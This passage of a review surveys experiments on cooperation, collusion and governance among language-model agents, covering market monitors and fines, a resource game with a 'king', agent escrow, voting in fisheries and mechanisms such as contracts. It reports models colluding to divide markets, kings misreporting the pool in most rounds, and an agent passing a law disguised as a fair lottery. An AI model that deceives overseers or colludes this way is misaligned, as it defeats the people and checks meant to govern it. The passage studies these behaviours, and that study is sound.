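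The two kinds of cooperation can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Mapping human anti-collusion mechanisms to multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists this "boundary problem" among the open challenges in policing collusion between agents.

### A public graph of states and sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define their institution as a governance graph, a public, machine-readable file that lists every state a firm can be in and every permitted move between them. A firm starts in the active state, and evidence of collusion moves it through increasingly severe penalties.

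| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | A clean record or a credit |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A firm earns a credit when the market's structure has recovered for two rounds in a row, and it can use the credit to lower its fine by one level.

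Two programs, the Oracle and the Controller, run the institution. The Oracle monitors public market data for four signs of collusion: firms that change output together, output that stays nearly identical across firms, a product with one dominant seller, and firms that specialise in one product. It detects these signs using fixed thresholds, without a language model. The Controller applies the penalties. It can take only the actions listed in the public file, and it records each one in a permanent log. Before every round, both firms receive a notice with their status, their fines and advice on how to recover.

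The researchers use the same deterrence condition, pS ≥ g, with g as the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, market division brings each firm an extra 356 per round. The lowest fine takes 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in more than 56% of rounds. At the top rate, expecting a fine in 20% of rounds is enough. But the ladder starts with a warning that carries no fine, so firms keep the extra profit from the rounds before the first fine. To deter collusion from the start, later fines must also offset that profit.

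### What the governance graph changed

The experiment had three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, the firms' prompts contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit and no rules about competition. In the "constitutional" condition, the prompts also contained a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that decisions might be monitored, but there was no penalty. In the institutional condition, the governance graph was in force.

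The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. The researchers tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, running each pair 15 times in each condition. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded Nash equilibrium levels.

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
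|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The governance graph lowered the mean grade for all six pairs. The ban in the prompt lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

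The threat of penalties alone rarely kept firms compliant. The Controller acted at least once in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Firms seem to have adjusted mostly after the Controller acted against them.

It is unclear how much of the adjustment came from the fines. The notices also included advice to "diversify across commodities" and updates on firms' progress every round, whereas the ban in the prompt was a fixed text. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice and updates.

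It is also unclear whether buyers benefited, because the grades measure how firms divided the market, not what buyers paid. Lin and colleagues had found that firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, each specialising in a different product, 85 units of each product reach the market at a price of 57.5, below the Nash price of 63.3. Buyers would be better off than in the equilibrium, but the run would be graded "severe" for the specialisation alone. With the governance graph, average total profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, but fines account for part of the drop, so it is weak evidence of lower prices.

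### An authority that can take what is left

An authority with the power to fine may use it for its own benefit. If the authority in the seven-agent game kept the fines, it would profit from convicting contributors. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests a related power, the right to take whatever the other players leave behind. Its design follows a 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker with human subjects.

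Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can normally take up to $30 per round. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Every dollar an agent takes adds 1/3 to its own payoff, and every dollar left in the pool adds 1/4 to the payoff of all four agents. Within a single round, taking a dollar is therefore better for the agent than leaving it, but worse for the group.

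Borah compared four versions of the game:

- All agents are equal and choose at the same time.
- A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit of $30.
- A king chooses last and may take everything that remains.
- A king with the same right also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and they do not see the true figure.

In each run, one model played all four agents. The table covers six of the eleven models and gives the number of runs, out of five per version, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

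| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who announced the size of the pool. Kings who made this announcement gave a false figure in 93.9% of rounds across the six models in the table. Most understated the pool, which encourages the others to take less and leaves more for the king. The word "king" probably did not cause these results, since neutral labels made no meaningful difference in the two models that Borah retested.

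Many of these kings also reduced their own earnings. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all of it earns 25 and the game ends. A king that takes $15 earns 20, and the pool recovers to $120, so it can earn 240 over 12 rounds. When Borah asked the six models directly to choose between immediate maximum extraction and a sustainable plan, they answered correctly at least 92% of the time. Most of them still ran the pool down when they played the game with a king, so self-interest did not reliably restrain the kings.

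The other agents changed their behaviour too. Agents running on GPT-5 took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8% of their moves under a boss and in 64% under a king. In their reasoning, they often treated cooperation as futile when nothing limited the king.

The king cannot fine anyone, so the experiment does not show how these models would use a power to punish. It does suggest capping what any authority can take and letting the players check its evidence. The governance graph in the Cournot experiment does both, since the public file sets the fines and the firms see the market data themselves.

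### Identity, escrow and disputes in practice

The experiments supply identities, evidence and fines, but the open internet provides none of these for agents by default. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that could provide them. One is identity binding, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent's actions. An intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed, for example in a legal case.

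Evidence could come from incident reports and from certificates about an agent's properties, though a certificate is reliable only if its issuer is. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. According to one study, sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Some of this infrastructure now exists. *ERC-8004* is a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Its smart contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting payments between agents. One registry gives each agent an identifier, another collects feedback from clients, and a third records independent checks of agents' work.

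These registries do not give an enforcer everything it needs. The specification states that fake identities can still inflate an agent's reputation, and it leaves penalties to other systems. *AgentValve* cites measurements showing that feedback rarely includes any declared evidence that the parties dealt with each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each identifier is a token its owner can transfer, so a good record can pass to somebody who did not earn it.

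*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that courts are little help because nobody can sue an agent, and proposes holding funds in escrow instead. Identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company, would give an injured party someone to sue, but escrow works even when nobody knows who is behind the agent. Suppose a buyer pays 10 for a service that costs the seller 6 to provide. If the payment is immediate and final, the seller earns 4 by delivering and 10 by not delivering. If the money stays in escrow until someone confirms delivery, a seller caught delivering nothing gets 0.

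Immediate payment is already common. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes x402, a standard with which agents pay for data or computing in a single exchange. The paper reports hundreds of millions of x402 payments, but the standard's basic scheme has no hold on the buyer's money that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify introduced an escrow contract for such purchases. The buyer can reclaim the money if the seller has not been paid within a limited time.

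AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, records what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Mohammadkhani and colleagues likewise describe it as a system for recording consent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, says that AP2 supports escrow, but *Quantifying Trust* (2026) says that it defines neither escrow nor dispute resolution.

With escrow, the outcome depends on whoever confirms delivery. If that party wrongly approves a missing service with probability e, a seller that delivers nothing earns 10e on average, so delivering is better only if e is below 0.4. If e is 0.5, the seller would also have to post a deposit of at least 2, which it loses if caught. *SoK* describes a marketplace where another agent judges the work before the escrow pays out, and warns that a seller could bribe the judge or secretly run it. In the Coinbase and Shopify design, the operator decides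 when to release the money. If it pays the seller before delivery, the buyer has to seek a refund.

An independent arbiter could hear such disputes. Mohammadkhani and colleagues include one as an option in their protocol, which is a company's draft specification from August 2026 with no measured results yet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance. It notes that these remedies work only at human speed, so an agent could make many more deals before anyone ruled on the first.

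## Voting, elected leaders and rules the agents make

In the experiments on central authority, the researchers decided who held power and what it covered. Agents can also decide these things by voting. They can vote on an action, such as how much each of them will fish this month. They can elect a leader, whose influence depends on the powers of the office. They can also vote on a rule that a program applies to everyone from then on.

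### When a vote changes the game

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma vote to cooperate, but nothing enforces the vote. Defecting still earns each player one point more whatever the other does, so both defect. The same happens if they elect a leader who can only recommend cooperation.

Now suppose they vote on a rule under which a program takes 1.5 points from anyone who defects. The fine is larger than the 1 point a player gains by defecting, so if the rule passes, both cooperate and get 2 points each. If it fails, both defect and get 1 each.

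When a rule needs both players' votes to pass, self-interested players have a reason to vote for it because it also restrains the other player. They have the same reason to sign a contract. A vote on an action works the same way if a program then carries out the winning action for everyone.

### Who can lose under majority rule

In larger groups, a binding vote can also hurt some players. In the three-player public goods game with an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5, suppose the players choose between two enforceable rules. The first requires everyone to contribute. The second also requires player 3 to pay 0.5 to each of the others.

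| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tribute rule | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Under majority rule, players 1 and 2 can pass the tribute, which leaves player 3 with half what it would have had without any rule. Total welfare is 4.5 under both rules, so comparing totals does not reveal the harm to player 3.

Unanimity prevents this because player 3 would veto any rule that left it with less than 1. Agents have the same protection when a contract needs everyone's signature. But a veto also lets one player block a rule that would benefit everyone else, or hold out for a larger share of the gains.

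Approval voting, which CoopEval uses to choose among contracts and mediators, lets each voter mark several options. If all three players mark every rule that leaves them better off than no rule, the equal rule gets three marks and the tribute gets two. But if players 1 and 2 mark only the tribute, it wins by two to one. Approval voting therefore favours widely acceptable rules only if voters mark options besides their favourite.

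### The GovSim fishery

Several experiments on voting among language models build on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) to test whether agents can manage a shared resource. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately and at the same time. They then see what the others took and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

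The agents can take 50 tons (10 each) from a full lake every month. If they take 60, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and a third attempt to take 60 empties the lake.

An agent that takes 20 tons while the others take 10 gains 10 tons at once. To refill the lake the next month, the group must leave 50 of the 80 tons in the water, so each agent can take only 6 tons instead of 10. The greedy agent is still 6 tons ahead, but the other four have lost 4 tons each, and the group has lost 10 tons in total.

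The models of 2024 did badly. Of the 15 that Piatti and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Most of the others never lasted that long, and many exhausted the resource in the first month.

Part of the problem was that the models failed to work out how their catches would affect the fish stock. Piatti and colleagues improved survival with a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt also states the catch above which the stock will shrink, so agents don't have to calculate it themselves. A leader who announces a sensible quota could help for the same reason, without changing anyone's incentives.

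Cooperation without enforcement was also fragile. In one test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one of the more successful runs, the original four talked the newcomer into taking less.

### Electing a leader who cannot give orders

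In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the fishery. In the usual version of AgentElect, their simulation, four of the eight agents are candidates and the other four vote. Each month, the candidates publish agendas with fishing quotas and plans for enforcing them. Each voter picks one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. A run lasts up to six months, and the fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 each month.

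All agents see the winner's agenda before they fish. After the harvest, only the leader receives the figures. It then writes a report on them and opens the discussion. The leader may lie in the report, though rivals can challenge it later. Each agent still chooses its own catch in private, and the program doesn't enforce the penalties threatened in an agenda, so the election gives a selfish agent no direct reason to fish less.

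The prompts give each candidate one of four characters, which determines how it weighs its own income against others'. An altruistic candidate puts others first, a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, an individualistic one cares only about itself, and a competitive one wants to do better than the rest. Faulkner and colleagues compared elections among different mixes of candidates with groups with a fixed leader of one type and groups with no leader. They ran each arrangement 20 times, using prompts to ask for honesty in ten runs and to allow deception in the other ten. The table gives the average survival time and total catch for the runs with the honesty prompts.

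| Model and group size | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 1.9 months, 118 tons | 4.5 months, 179 tons | 5.8 months, 221 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 3.5 months, 153 tons | 5.4 months, 178 tons | 6.0 months, 173 tons |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 1.0 months, 100 tons | 5.6 months, 161 tons | 6.0 months, 173 tons |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.9 months, 114 tons | 5.7 months, 213 tons | 6.0 months, 224 tons |

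Newer models have since overtaken all three. Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% over having no leader. Averaging the results they list for each model, group size and type of prompt gives smaller gains, about 43% for catch and 58% for survival time.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents without a leader kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing, but they caught only about 19 tons a month. Electing a leader did not make the stock last longer, but it let the agents catch almost twice as much without destroying it.

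Voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, which mattered because groups with a fixed competitive leader usually emptied the lake in the first month. But groups did even better when the researchers appointed a prosocial leader. Across all eight combinations of model, group size and prompt, more runs survived under that leader than under elected ones, and the total catch was higher in seven. An election is useful when nobody knows in advance which candidate would lead well. However, a prompt gave the good leaders their character, and that is a value-side intervention.

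Another difference is that the leaderless groups had only neutral agents, while half the members of elected groups had one of the four characters. These characters affected how much the agents themselves fished. In the evenly mixed GPT-4.1 groups, altruistic candidates caught about 2 tons a month and competitive ones about 13.

Timing may have mattered even more. Agents in leaderless groups made their first catch before they could discuss a limit, while agents in the other groups had already read an agenda with a quota. All the leaderless groups of 20 emptied the lake in that first month. Choosing one of the agendas by lot instead of by vote would show how much the vote contributes.

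### Laws that run as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets agents make binding rules for a simulated fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish per round to survive. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it is permanently eliminated.

After each harvest, the agents discuss possible laws and can write them as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, take back part of what an agent catches above its cap, move savings between agents and a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the game. Software first runs each proposal on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create or destroy resources, or that set a cap so low that an agent would starve. If a law is rejected, the agent that wrote it has two chances to fix it. Voters see a one-sentence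 summary and the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm tested eight models, five times each, in three environments. A run counts as intact if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents have removed some members by law.

| | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
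|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls from 50 to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 50 to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, self-governance raised the share of intact runs by 22.5 percentage points. Five of the eight models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one. The overall gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211).

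These models also did better without laws than the 2024 models did. At least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5% of the abundance runs, despite the added risk of starvation.

Under fatal scarcity, limits on fishing are not enough to prevent starvation. Once the sustainable catch has fallen to 28 tons, the lake can feed four agents but not five. The group must either have saved enough in the early rounds or remove an agent.

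The agents often proposed removals but rarely approved them. Under fatal scarcity, they voted on 118 laws whose preview named the agents to be removed, and only two passed. Self-interest explains part of this. Agents voted for their own removal only 6% of the time, and 91 of the 118 laws would have removed at least two agents, often including the law's author. But agents that would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time, even though they stood a better chance of surviving with fewer agents sharing the resources.

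Other obstacles remained when Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote. Every proposed removal took effect, but only 15% of runs were intact, and the group still overfished in almost half of all rounds. The agent also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the majority had, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of abolishing the vote.

Two other changes each raised the intact share to 27.5%, or eleven runs. The first gave the group a treasury of 100 tons at the start. The lake falls 7 tons short of the group's needs each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, but only if the agents passed a law to distribute it. Ten of the eleven intact runs with a treasury kept all five members. The second change let the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted. In all eleven of those intact runs, the group had removed members.

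The two removals that passed under fatal scarcity show how majority rule can treat a minority. In one run, after an agent had starved, the remaining four voted 3 to 1 to remove a named member. In the other, a law removed four of the five agents, including its author. It passed 3 to 2, and all three votes in favor came from agents it removed. This was the only run with ordinary voting that ended without starvation. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The software check accepted the law because it tests whether a law obeys the rules on resources, not whether its description is accurate.

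The information on the ballot also had a large effect on approval. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would remove an agent. Models approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed at once, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most voters mentioned the delayed removal when they explained their vote, so they had not missed it. Approval fell to 32.6% when the ballot also stated who would be removed later. The designer of the preview therefore has some control over which laws pass.

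The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, models accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding an instruction to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Because one added note changed the outcome this much, the result is weak evidence of what the same voters would do on another platform.

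### Deliberated rules against evolved rules

Agents that write their own rules may do worse than a designer who can test many rules in advance. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared the two approaches using six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent with the lowest contribution, wealth or progress, depending on the environment.

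In the deliberation condition, the agents started without rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote. In the evolution condition, a language model repeatedly revised sets of rules, and a program tested them in simulated games and kept the ones that scored best. The agents then played a new game under the winning set. A third group of runs had no rules. The score was

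0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm,

where each part ranges from 0 to 1. Because of the overseer, survival was the same in all three conditions.

| Environment | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, where two teams gather materials and can attack or steal | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
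| Trading between pairs with private needs | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Evolved rules did clearly better in the first two environments, but the differences in trading were not significant. In the public goods game, productivity was 48% without rules, 56% with deliberated rules and 74% with evolved ones. Productivity is average wealth as a percentage of what a player would earn if everyone contributed fully for all 40 rounds. Removed players stop earning, so even a group that always contributed everything would reach only 75%.

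Under the evolved rules for the public goods game, agents are to contribute all 10 tokens every round and spend one token on punishing a player who gave less. Agents did not propose costly peer punishment in any of the 30 deliberation runs. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the performance gap to this difference, and argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members.

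Their data point to a different explanation. In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted some kind of penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for low contributors. They were willing to sanction each other but left enforcement to an authority, which is a reasonable way to avoid second-order free-riding. But no such authority existed and the program never applied the penalties, so an agent that broke these rules lost nothing. The trading game also had no action for punishing anyone, so agents in a third of the runs had little opportunity to propose punishing each other directly.

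Punishment probably does not explain the success of the evolved rules either. The harm score, which the paper's appendix defines for the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run of that game. The simpler explanation is that the agents obeyed the rules, which told them directly to contribute everything. The threat of punishment could also have worked in principle, since withholding 10 tokens gains a player 7.5 and three punishers could take away 9. Both kinds of rules were only text in the agents' prompts, so they acted more like a value-side intervention than an institution.

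The evolved rules also had the advantage of applying from the first turn, while the deliberating agents played ten turns before their first vote. The search could test rules by the scores they produced, whereas the deliberating agents had no trial games and voted without debating the proposals. In the gridworld, several of the evolved rules were simply good advice on how to play, such as depositing materials as soon as possible.

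A further test, with a multiplier of 1, suggests that clear instructions also helped in the public goods game. At that multiplier, the pot returns exactly what the players put in, so contributions can't change the group's total wealth. Yet groups without rules ended up about 13% poorer than those with evolved rules. If nobody punished anyone, agents must have lost tokens in some other way, perhaps by failing to make a valid move.

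The evolved rules failed when Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contributed token lost a quarter of its value. Agents still followed the instruction to contribute everything and received 7.5 tokens per round, although they could have kept 10. The evolved rules scored 0.48, below both no rules (0.51) and deliberated rules (0.54). Deliberating agents knew the new multiplier and could write rules to suit it, but the researchers did not repeat the search for evolved rules with that multiplier. They suggest starting with evolved rules and letting the agents amend them, but they have not yet tested this.

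## Contracts, mediators and sanctions compared on the same tasks

Most of the experiments described so far test one mechanism in a game chosen to suit it. Their results are hard to compare because the games, models and measures of success differ. Two studies keep the task and the models fixed and change only the mechanism. Mediators work well in both, but contracts rank first in one study and below plain communication in the other.

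### The CoopEval experiment

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses four dilemmas. Three are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three-player public goods game and the trust game from the first section. The fourth is the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If they pick the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both pick 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6. The other then does best by picking 3, and the undercutting continues until both pick 2.

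The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of entrants played every game three times under each mechanism except reputation, where partners keep changing. The entrants made over 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, used neutral labels for the actions and did not name the games, but Gemini still recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs.

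The researchers compared the games without any mechanism to five conditions:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Under simple reputation, players meet new partners each round and see how those partners acted recently.
- Extended reputation adds the records of the partners' earlier partners, and of the partners before them.
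- Under mediation, each player drafts a plan that states which action the mediator takes for its delegators, depending on how many there are.
- Under contracts, each player drafts a list with one number per action. Anyone who takes the action receives that amount from the other players or, if the number is negative, pays it to them.

The players then choose one draft by approval voting. Without the vote, they would have to coordinate on one of several similar drafts, and two players who delegated to different mediators would gain nothing. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

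### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four families of mechanism. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, then mediation and contracts each have a subgame perfect equilibrium with the better outcome's payoffs. The same holds for repetition and extended reputation if another round is likely enough.

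The proofs use trigger strategies, in which each player does their part in the better outcome as long as everyone else has. If anyone deviates, all players return to the original equilibrium. This threat is credible because no player gains by leaving that equilibrium while the others play it.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 in every later round. With an 80% chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so the defector gives up 4 points on average to gain 1. A chance of another round of at least 50% is enough to deter defection.

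When partners change, the trigger needs a rule for who deserves punishment. Every player starts in good standing and loses it by defecting on partners in good standing, but not by defecting on partners in bad standing. To judge a past defection, a player therefore has to know the victim's standing, which is why the proof needs the extended records.

The mediator in the proof works like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma and plays the old equilibrium unless everyone delegates. Under the contract, anyone who does their part receives a large sum from every other player. If all players do their part, the payments cancel. The players approve only this mediator or contract, and if another draft wins, they play the old equilibrium.

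The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, but in all these dilemmas it is also a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect unconditionally. If the others will defect in every round, a player gains nothing by cooperating, and if the others won't sign a contract, signing it alone has no effect. For the experiment's versions of repetition and reputation, which show only three rounds of history, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker guarantee, because the equilibrium may depend on threats that players wouldn't carry out.

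### What the models achieved

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
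| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In CoopEval, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time when there was no mechanism. This included Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning, although earlier work had linked such selfishness to reasoning. That work included the public goods experiment in which o1 and o3 contributed least.

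Contracts have the highest average, but most of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. The two score almost the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both score lower than repetition in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check, where each player could earn at most 5. Contracts helped least in this game, raising the average payoff from 3.67 without a mechanism to 4.33, compared with 4.71 for mediation, 4.79 for repetition and 4.96 for simple reputation. A hunter who expects the other to go for the stag has no reason to defect, so a good record may be enough to reassure a partner.

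Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 on average under contracts, less than the 1 it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all contribute. Claude's result varied a lot between the three repetitions, so a few lopsided matches may account for it. Even so, being able to refuse a contract protects a player only if it can recognise bad terms.

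### Drafting, voting and signing

A mechanism that the players write themselves works only if one of them writes a good version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the draft contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

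The trust game was harder. Claude's contracts achieved the cooperative outcome in 83% of cases, and the other models' contracts did so in only 50% to 67%, possibly because the temptation to defect is larger. An owner gains 10 points by keeping the returns instead of sharing them, so the contract has to shift the payoffs by at least 10 points in favor of sharing, compared with 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

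Voting made up for many bad drafts because a group needs only one good draft. If each of three players writes a workable draft 65% of the time, about 96% of games will have at least one. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one draft won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game.

Players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates. Delegation was less reliable, mainly because of GPT-4o and Qwen. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its dominant action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Such lapses do more damage in larger groups. If each player delegates 80% of the time, everyone delegates in 64% of two-player games but only 51% of three-player games. This may explain much of mediation's low score in the public goods game.

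### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs. With a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to read a history, work out what it predicts and decide how to respond.

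The models' behaviour under reputation fits this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their decisions, far more often than under any other mechanism. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also did worse with the extended records, although the theorem depends on the extra information. Under simple reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a good reputation should be more valuable when another round is more likely.

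Legibility is probably only part of the explanation, because the guarantees are equal only in a narrow sense. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperation is the best action whatever the others do, so a player doesn't have to predict their actions. Under repetition and reputation, cooperating benefits a player only if the others respond to it in later rounds. A model that understood these rules perfectly could still defect because it expected the others to defect.

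Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms. For example, players in the reputation conditions had no way to agree on how to judge a record, and a version with a shared norm might do better.

### Selection among the models

The scores so far are calculated as if all six entrants were equally common. In practice, people would probably switch to the models that earned them more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common.

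Each entrant starts with one sixth of the population. The program uses the recorded matches to calculate each entrant's average payoff against the current mix. It then multiplies each entrant's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. If one entrant consistently earns 1 point more than another, its share relative to the other grows by about 10.5% per step and reaches almost 150 times its starting value after 50 steps. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps.

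| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

(Reputation has no score after selection because players keep changing partners, so the results don't provide a payoff for each pairing of models.)

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only entrant that often cooperated, and welfare fell even lower. With a mechanism, models that failed to cooperate with the others became less common. The score changed most with repetition in the public goods game, rising from 0.33 to 0.99.

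The simulation changes each model's share of the population but not its behaviour, so the scores near 1 describe how the surviving models treat each other. For a new platform, which would face a mixed population, the scores with equal shares are a better guide. The simulation also selects only among the six entrants. It cannot produce a new agent that specialises in exploiting the survivors, and CoopEval did not include one.

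### A marketplace with eight sets of rules

CoopEval has no condition with fines or punishment. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) includes both in a simulated market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit. It gains nothing from consuming its own good and 3 from consuming each unit of the other two. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gains 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

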